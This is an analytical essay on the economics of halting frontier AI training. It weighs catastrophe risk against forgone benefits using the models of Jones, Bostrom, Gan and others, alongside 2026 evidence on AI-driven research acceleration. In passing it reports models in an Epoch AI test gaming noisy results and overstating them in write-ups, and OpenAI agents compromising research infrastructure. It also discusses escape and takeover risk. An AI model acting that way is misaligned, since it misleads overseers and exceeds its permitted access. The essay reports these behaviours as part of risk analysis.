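Earlier economic models mostly assumed one kind of learning, and their advice differed depending on which kind they assumed. In *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the harms as time passes. Slow adoption then makes sense because less of the economy will depend on the technology if the harms prove serious. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans assumes that people discover harms through use. Slow adoption then delays the discovery along with the benefits, so faster adoption can be better, especially if people can reverse it.

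Both papers are about adoption. A halt to training leaves existing models in use, so much of the learning Gans has in mind would continue, but the halt would cut off learning about models that nobody has trained yet. How much this matters depends on whether current models already have the next generation's dangers in a weaker form. If they do, researchers can study those dangers during a halt. Otherwise, only scaling would reveal them, and the first sign might be the catastrophe itself, which is why the value of learning by scaling is multiplied by 1 − h in the formula above.

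*Optimal Learning on Climate Change* treats a change of course as an experiment. In its model, global temperature rises in each period by

α + βc + ε

where c is emissions and ε is random variation. If warming has natural causes, β is zero and the temperature rises by α on average, whatever people emit. If emissions cause it, α is zero and the rise is βc. At the level of emissions where βc happens to equal α, both theories predict the same warming, and a sceptic could watch the thermometer forever without learning which is right.

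The further emissions move from that level, the easier it is to tell the theories apart. If ε is equally likely to be anywhere from −e to e, the chance that one reading shows which theory is right is the gap between the two predictions divided by 2e. Because only a cut is reversible, a sceptic who expects to learn more can even have reason to want tighter limits on emissions than someone who is already convinced.

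Something similar happened with acid rain. In the 1960s, more and more Norwegian lakes and streams became acidic, and people disagreed about why. Governments cut sulphur emissions drastically anyway. After several years the acidity fell, which left little doubt that human activity was the cause. A first effect on temperature would take longer to appear, around ten years.

AI companies could run a much faster experiment of this kind. When AI assistance, research staff and computing power all grow together, it is hard to tell which of them is speeding up research. A company could withdraw its AI agents from a randomly chosen half of its research teams for two months. If those teams fell back to their old pace, AI assistance was probably responsible for the speedup. A halt to training wouldn't provide this information by itself, but the company could run the experiment during one.

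### What the late-2026 evidence could settle

The most direct evidence about takeoff comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

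Ordinary progress could produce such a reading, but not easily. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

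For the decision, it matters more whether the acceleration will continue to build. If the pace merely stayed at double, progress that would have taken two years would take one, which is serious but not explosive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be speeding up researchers to double the overall pace. The steps are as follows:

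1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute is growing at its old rate, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
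3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra's estimate also suggests that other inputs strongly limit research, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace.

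METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Testing whether that acceleration happens would probably require scores from two or three more generations of models, which might take six months. A halt would prevent any such scores. Companies could still measure part of the trend by tracking how much computing power they need to train a small model to a fixed score, because that amount falls as methods improve and measuring it doesn't require a more capable system.

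Other evidence doesn't require a new model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A government could obtain it in weeks, whether or not it had ordered a halt. The evidence might still be unclear, because METR thought much of what was hidden had several plausible interpretations.

Between August and November, evidence of fast progress at Anthropic grew stronger but did not settle whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. Anthropic had promised to treat a doubling of its pace of progress, if AI was plausibly the cause, as a sign of dramatic acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, but wrote in a private version of the same report that the factor was plausibly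 higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

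Speed is also only part of the danger. In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report that covers misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers don't want. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. This finding is about equally likely under takeoff and ordinary progress, so it does little to distinguish them. But takeoff would quickly make models more capable, which would remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Decisive evidence would have to show that a model capable of great harm was still safe. Researchers could develop and try out the tests for this during a halt, though the final proof might require a more capable model.

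OpenAI's figures are more detailed but less informative about takeoff. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers OpenAI's use of agents, its experiments and its own version of the capabilities index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

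Agents would get better at such tasks under either theory. OpenAI itself warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. Several more months of rising success rates would therefore be weak evidence for either theory. The index would be more useful, particularly if it showed the same acceleration as Anthropic's.

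Coming up with good ideas may be the hardest task to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups overstated their results. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still didn't match the human method.

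This failure is expected under ordinary progress, but it could also happen during takeoff, because AI can speed up research a lot while people still supply the ideas. A success would be more informative. If the chance of success in the next six months is 50% under takeoff and 10% under ordinary progress, a success would multiply the odds of takeoff by five, while another failure would cut them by only a little under half. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test. It will need new papers each time, because later models will have been trained on the old ones. Using several papers would give a much more reliable result than using one.

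The AI Futures Project changed its view the most. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate, from which they calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of their published scenario. Their update is therefore not a second piece of evidence for takeoff. It shows that one estimate can greatly change the views of well-informed people, so waiting for such estimates has some value. But if the forecast is right, the evidence that confirms it may arrive too late to be useful.

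The table's probabilities for each reading are rough guesses for illustration. "Ordinary progress" includes a single jump in pace that doesn't build on itself.

| Evidence | Chance of this reading under takeoff | Chance under ordinary progress | Time to a decisive reading | Would a halt stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: Anthropic's pace has about doubled | 60% | 15% | About six months | Mostly |
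| OpenAI: agents complete more research tasks | 90% | 70% | Unlikely to be decisive alone | Partly |
| Owen and Bye: models fail to invent a training method | 60% | 90% | Several months and several papers | Only for new models |
| Lifland and colleagues: shorter forecasts | Adds nothing to METR's estimate | Adds nothing to METR's estimate | During 2027 | Yes |

The likelihood ratios are 4, 1.3 and 0.67. If the chance of takeoff was 20% before these readings, it is now about 46%, and the probability of danger has risen from 10% to 20%. If METR's ratio were 2 instead of 4, the chance of takeoff would be 30%, and if it were 10, the chance would be 68%. Almost all of the change comes from this one estimate, and most of the evidence behind it isn't public. Checking it is probably worth more than collecting further figures on how well agents perform research tasks.

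The next reports may also be less clear than these. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A decision maker therefore can't assume that the evidence will improve every month, the way weather forecasts improve as a storm approaches.

### Why faster takeoff helps and hurts

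The faster capabilities rise, the more easily people can distinguish takeoff from ordinary progress, but the less time they have to act. Suppose we measure capability in months of ordinary progress, and each monthly reading of the pace has a standard error of one such month. The average of *n* readings then has a standard error of 1/√*n*. If we call the evidence decisive once the gap between takeoff and ordinary progress is three times that error, then progress at *a* times the ordinary pace takes 9/(*a* − 1)² readings to detect, rounded up.

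Suppose also that the point of no return is 24 months of ordinary progress away, and that people need three more months to check the evidence, reach a decision and carry out a halt.

| Pace of progress | Months of readings needed | Months until a halt takes effect | Months until the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times ordinary | 36 | 39 | 16 |
| 3 times ordinary | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 times ordinary | 1 | 4 | 3 |

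Only the middle case leaves enough time. In the slow case the signal is too faint, and in the fast case the first reading is decisive but the government can't respond quickly enough. Halving the measurement error would shorten the wait for clear evidence in the slow case to 12 months, comfortably before the point of no return. It wouldn't help in the fast case, where the government would have to cut its response time from three months to less than two.

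These figures assume a steady pace. If a takeoff builds on itself, early readings could look like the slow case even when the time remaining is closer to that of the fast case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks, but adds that progress could also slow down. A decision maker who can't yet tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down shouldn't assume that a real takeoff would be obvious in time.

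### Small experiments as a third choice

A decision maker can also run small experiments to get evidence without full-scale development. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a firm that can adopt AI fully, hold off, or pay for a pilot. The firm can lose at most the cost of the pilot, and the pilot is better than holding off exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds that cost. Greater uncertainty about future AI increases the value of both holding off and running a pilot, so it doesn't by itself favour one over the other.

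Researchers could run small experiments during a halt in AI development. They could repeat Epoch AI's test on existing models for thousands of dollars, withdraw AI agents from some teams, or train small models to see how fast methods are improving. A riskier experiment would be to train one model slightly beyond the current frontier, on isolated computers and without using it in further research.

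The two-period example gives an idea of what experiments could be worth. With h at 0.5, s at 0 and the second choice again final, a halt with a 30% chance of bringing decisive evidence is worth 3.42, compared with 5.8 for continuing. If experiments raised that chance to 70%, the halt would be worth 7.02. They would justify a halt as long as their cost and added risk totaled less than 1.22. Even if the riskiest experiment had a 5% no-return chance, this would subtract at most 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5.

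OpenAI's experience last summer shows how restricting some models can shift training to others. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it placed further security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the fall. An experiment meant to show what happens when training stops would have to cover all of a company's models, or it would mostly show researchers moving to different ones.

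Small experiments may also miss dangers that depend on scale. Tests on today's models could show that AI assistance is speeding up research but reveal little about whether people could control a much more capable system. Researchers who expect this problem can make each experiment slightly larger than the last and continue only if the results justify it. This would be a cautious version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, and each step would carry its own chance of passing the point of no return.

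## Putting numbers on catastrophe and forgone progress

The examples so far set the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the benefit of safe AI at 12. Both figures are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. For someone choosing between developing advanced AI immediately and never developing it, only their ratio matters. If L is the loss and B the benefit, each compared with never developing AI, then developing it immediately is better if the probability of catastrophe is below B/(B + L). With L = 100 and B = 12, this threshold is 10.7%, as in the two-period example. Researchers' estimates of L and B give thresholds from about 2% to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

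### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones models a society that can use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. He published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), but the figures here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). Each year the AI runs, it raises consumption by 10%, a deliberately generous figure, and has a 1% chance of causing extinction, a number Jones says is made up.

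A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The 1% risk to life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so the society should keep going. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. The society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain from growth.

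How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure of relative risk aversion that Gollier and colleagues used. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are. In that case, the society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it shouldn't run the AI at all, because the risk costs 12% of consumption from the start.

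In a second model, the society chooses once whether to adopt AI forever, and all the risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
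| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth. Welfare is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare is 6 today and can never reach 7, so no increase in consumption could raise it by more than a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway.

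Longer lives don't run into this limit. In Jones's model, the value of the future is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the death rate and a net discount rate. With a net discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year cuts this sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. For that gain, a society can accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The lower death rate accounts for nearly all of the 26% to 30% in the lower rows.

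Caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious if AI only makes them richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the tolerable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, discounting less raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever and those extra people count for a great deal. Jones shows that even if the number of births stays fixed, so the population doesn't grow forever, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% risk to double lifespans.

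These cutoffs compare having AI with never having it, so they apply to a permanent ban. A temporary halt gives up far less. If we add a one-year delay to the same model, with γ at 2, longer lives and a 10% risk of extinction, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least about half a percentage point. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than give up AI forever should still support a one-year halt that cuts the risk from 10% to 9%.

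### Houlden's pauses

Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, but leaves this option out of the model. Tom Houlden added it in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024). Houlden first assumed the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes stopping less of a sacrifice. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

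Houlden then modeled a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the cut in risk was the larger one. The largest gain in the value of the future was 3.27%, and the losses in other cases were around 0.4%.

A high γ makes Jones's society cautious, yet it counts against a pause, because a cautious society would run the AI only briefly anyway. With γ at 2 and 30% growth, under Jones's formula, it would stop after about five years, at a total risk of 5%. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth then lowers that total by only half a percentage point.

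Finally, Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming that each year of pausing cut the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only when the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. The best pause could be long, such as one of 13 years that cut the yearly risk to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had sometimes settled on an answer that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in two more cases. The essay still shows the old table, which understates the case for pausing.

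### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases expected lifespan when

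(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. In the terms used above, B is 1,360 years and L is 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

This too is a choice between now and never. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying of other causes. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ for the risk of an immediate launch, and r for the rate at which research reduces it. The best delay is

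t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and this threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% gets there in eight months. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
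| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Delays are long when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

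Other assumptions can change these results a lot in borderline cases. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years, because the later centuries of a long life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero, because impatient people want the better life soon. If people are also mildly averse to gambling with their lifespan, the best delay rises again to 1.1 years.

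### Pausing once the dangerous system exists

Safety research might speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom models this as a "safety windfall". In his model, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. A 50% risk would fall to 35% after the first stage and 26% after the second. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause once the system exists lasts between a few months and a few years.

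The windfall can even be a reason to speed up development before the system is finished. In one scenario, ordinary development would take ten years, with the risk starting at 20% and falling by 5% a year. People should skip those ten years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", counts against halting frontier training today and in favour of a pause just before full deployment.

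That advice relies on the finished system being safe to keep while people study it. In the main version of the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. If a system could escape or fall into the wrong hands before then, the point of no return might come during the pause or before it. Bostrom considers the related possibility that AI close to this level could double the ordinary death rate, and finds that it shortens the best pause.

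Another version adds tests. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its risk at that point. Such a test can separate terrible systems from acceptable ones, but not good ones from mediocre ones, because a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. The best policy is therefore a rule for responding to test results rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

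*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this policy, which uses test results to decide when to launch, with one that faces the same uncertainty but has no tests. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15% to 17%, because people can be less careful when their system keeps passing. Tests increase welfare in both cases, but by at most 3.6% in any scenario. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are few and weak, and warns that tests help only if people let the results affect the launch.

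### Objections to the 97% threshold

The mathematician Olle Häggström, once strongly influenced by Bostrom's work on AI risk, responded with *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026). He objects, among other things, that Bostrom leaves out future generations after doing much to persuade people that they matter. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper covers only existing people and leaves the wider view for later work. Häggström thinks this is too convenient, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work is done.

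Häggström also argues that most people would refuse the gamble. They would probably reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for risk aversion, but the mild version in the paper would lower the simple threshold only from 97% to about 93%. But refusing a 1% risk would imply that 1,400 more years are worth barely 1% more than 40, and few people would stand by that if they believed the offer. They may refuse because they doubt the offer, or because they care about humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan.

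The third objection concerns consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention the subject. Calculating average lifespans can't answer this objection, particularly because people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, while young and comfortable people would do better with a later one.

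Within Bostrom's own framework, the assumed death rate also overstates how many people would die because of a short delay. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The constant rate gives the right life expectancy only by having far too many people die early and too few die late. With 0.8% in the formula, the eight-month delay becomes roughly ten years. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on life expectancy.

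Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could backfire in many ways. Häggström fears that politicians and company leaders will use it as a guide anyway.

### Counting future people

On the impersonal view, the lives of people who don't exist yet count too. The deaths caused by a delay still matter, but extinction would also prevent every later generation. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, and the new paper acknowledges that very long delays could be best on this view if they reduced the risk.

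The main limit on such delays is that something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this background risk against the risk from launching. People should launch when the yearly improvement in their chance of a successful launch, as a proportion of that chance, has fallen to the yearly background risk of extinction. If b is the background risk and safety research reduces the launch risk at rate r, this happens when the launch risk reaches

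b/(b + r)

This is Bostrom's threshold with b in place of the ordinary death rate and no mortality after the launch. The same equation works for both views, which differ only in which deaths they count during the delay. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people should launch after 29 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%, compared with Bostrom's eight months. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should wait about eight years.

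The impersonal argument for delay is therefore weaker for anyone who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence could prevent. It is also weaker if AI systems that displaced humanity would have valuable lives. But the argument doesn't require certainty that AI is dangerous, because even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay.

### The danger of standing still and the danger of advancing

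Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff has two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the risk per month of having a system of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the risk of each advance to a more capable one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. A halt stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

Delay therefore reduces the risk only if people use the time well. Gan adds up the monthly hazards to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start of takeoff, safety research reduces all later hazard at a rate of 8.6% a month, so a month's halt removes 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 from H. Using the existing system for another month adds 0.002. The net reduction of 0.117 lowers the chance of catastrophe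 from 75% to about 72%.

This saving shrinks as takeoff proceeds and becomes a loss after month 15.9. A year's halt at the outset cuts the risk to 15% if the company gives safety research the computing power that normally goes to building stronger models. If safety research keeps its usual share, the same halt leaves a risk of 40%.

These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including its view that careful regulation would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a one-year halt and set the productivity of safety research so that the halt would reduce the risk to that level. The 0.117 therefore follows from the forecasters' views rather than from a measurement. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with a median risk of only 5% to 10%.

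Gan's figures can still be compared with Bostrom's. If the risk is 75%, a month's delay is worthwhile on Bostrom's assumptions when it cuts the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, and on Gan's figures it cuts the risk by three points. If the total risk were 10% and safety research were equally productive, a month's delay would cut the risk by about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.18 that Bostrom's assumptions require. So even someone who counts only existing people should support an early halt if they accept Gan's view of safety research. Gan and Bostrom disagree mostly about timing. Bostrom expects the best safety research to come once the finished system exists, whereas in Gan's main scenario research is equally productive throughout and keeping a finished system is dangerous.

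Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting the computing power for capability research enough to delay the end of takeoff by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's halt at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company gains computing power during the halt and afterwards moves through the dangerous levels faster. If sudden jumps in capability are especially dangerous, the halt could instead raise the chance of catastrophe.

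A regulator might want to promise the public both a *risk ceiling*, which caps the danger in any month, and a *development deadline*, which caps how late any advance may arrive. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, which Gan sets at a year. In the scenario, without any safety research, the last system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and 30 months are available, the 18 of takeoff plus the extra year. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

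Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original course of development a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, with no service at all for the first 30 months.

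Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other, so the model provides no way to determine how much service an extra point of safety is worth. Gan also assumes that regulators can measure the danger each month and that the danger ends when takeoff does.

### Making AI safer or only learning whether it is safe

During a halt, researchers might make AI less dangerous, or they might only find out how dangerous it is. These two benefits can have very different values. Houlden and Gan model the reduction in danger, and the earlier calculations of quasi-option value covered the value of learning about it.

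Suppose the probability of catastrophe is p. Perfect information lets people abandon AI if it is dangerous, which avoids the loss L in those cases, or pL on average. Perfect safety research lets them avoid the catastrophe and still get the benefits B, which is worth p(L + B) on average. The table uses a p of 10% and ignores losses from delay.

| | Earlier example (L = 100, B = 12) | Bostrom's lifespans (L = 40 years, B = 1,360 years) |
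|---|---|---|
| Learning for certain whether AI is dangerous | 10 | 4 years |
| Removing the danger | 11.2 | 140 years |

In the earlier example, information and safety are worth almost the same. With Bostrom's lifespans, information is worth only 3% as much as safety, since someone who learns that superintelligence would be fatal still has only 40 years to live. Information is worth L/(L + B) as much as safety, which is 1 minus the threshold for going ahead, so a threshold of 97% gives 3%.

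On Bostrom's assumptions, a halt that reveals the truth about the danger but doesn't make AI any safer justifies a delay of at most about seven weeks, or five months using the actual death rate. A halt that removes the danger justifies more than four years. People who expect huge benefits from AI should therefore ask mainly what safety researchers would achieve during a halt. Those who think the harm of a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefits of AI can justify a halt by the evidence it would produce, even if it didn't make AI safer.

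Unlike information, a safer system helps even a government that had already decided to go ahead. But a halt doesn't make AI safer by itself, and Houlden warns that it has to come with investment in safety research. Evidence can make that research more valuable by showing where the problems are. In Bostrom's test model, people respond to a failed test by continuing to work on the system instead of giving it up, so the information helps them reach the 1,400 years.

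### What makes each loss dominate

| Assumption | Catastrophe matters more if | Forgone progress matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The discount rate is low and AI mainly makes people richer, or it is high and AI mainly makes their lives longer | The discount rate is low and AI makes lives much longer for many generations, or it is high and AI soon makes life much better |
| Future people | They count, and a catastrophe would prevent them from existing | Only people alive today count, especially the old and the sick |
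| Safety progress | Research during a halt would quickly reduce the risk | Research would achieve little, or would work much better on a finished system that is safe to keep |
| Chance of recovery | Nobody could regain control of AI | Many people would survive and could rebuild, while a ban would be hard to repeal |
| Duration of a halt | It is short and sure to end | It is likely to last for decades or become permanent |

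## Keeping a later halt possible

The case for waiting depends on someone halting AI development later if the evidence turns out badly. They will need the legal power to do it, a way to see what companies are training, and enough time to act. They must also still want to halt, even if a rival is close behind or the economy depends on the next model. If any of these is missing, a later halt is not a real option, and its value should not count in favour of waiting.

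### What a working halt is worth

In the break-even example, continuing is worth 10.8 − 10h if bad news always leads to a halt. Let f be the chance that it doesn't, even though there is still time. In the one case in ten in which development is dangerous, that failure costs 100, so continuing is worth

10.8 − 10h − 10f(1 − h)

The last term is the most it makes sense to give up for a halt that is certain to work, if the alternative is to continue without one. With h at 5% and f at 50%, it is 4.75, or 40% of what safe AI would yield.

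A guaranteed later halt is worth less if the government could also halt now. When f is 50%, waiting is worth 5.55, and an immediate halt with a 20% chance of sticking is worth 7.78. Guaranteeing a later halt would raise the value of waiting to 10.3, so the guarantee would add 2.52 over halting immediately. Without the guarantee, waiting is better than an immediate halt only if f is below about 27%. But a government that couldn't halt next year probably couldn't halt today either, and then the better estimate of the guarantee's value is 4.75, the gain over waiting without it.

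Officials may underestimate f, the chance that an attempted halt fails. Suppose a halt needs the consent of four institutions, and each has a 90% chance of giving it. If they decide independently, the halt goes ahead only 66% of the time, so f is 34%. A drill would provide better evidence than these guessed numbers. The government could order each company to suspend a training run for a day, then record how long the company took to stop and whether outside inspectors could confirm that it had.

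### How a rival removes the reason to postpone

Competition is the most obvious reason a later halt might fail. For an investor with no competitors, uncertainty is a reason to postpone. Postponing was worth $386 to Pindyck's widget firm, while building at once was worth $300. If the two possible prices were $180 and $20 instead of $150 and $50, building at once would still be worth $300, but postponing would be worth $536. Postponing would be worth more because the firm would gain more if the price rose and lose nothing extra if it fell, since it wouldn't build in that case.

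Suppose that a rival might take the whole market during that year. With the original prices, the firm should build at once if the chance of this is above 22%, but with the more volatile prices, that threshold rises to 44%. So volatility can justify waiting despite competition, and economists have found cases in which rivals all hold back for this reason.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, is different. The loser gets almost nothing, and holding back gives no protection against the winner's mistakes. In the model, two players compete to deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. Deploying costs I, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

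leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The argument then has three steps.

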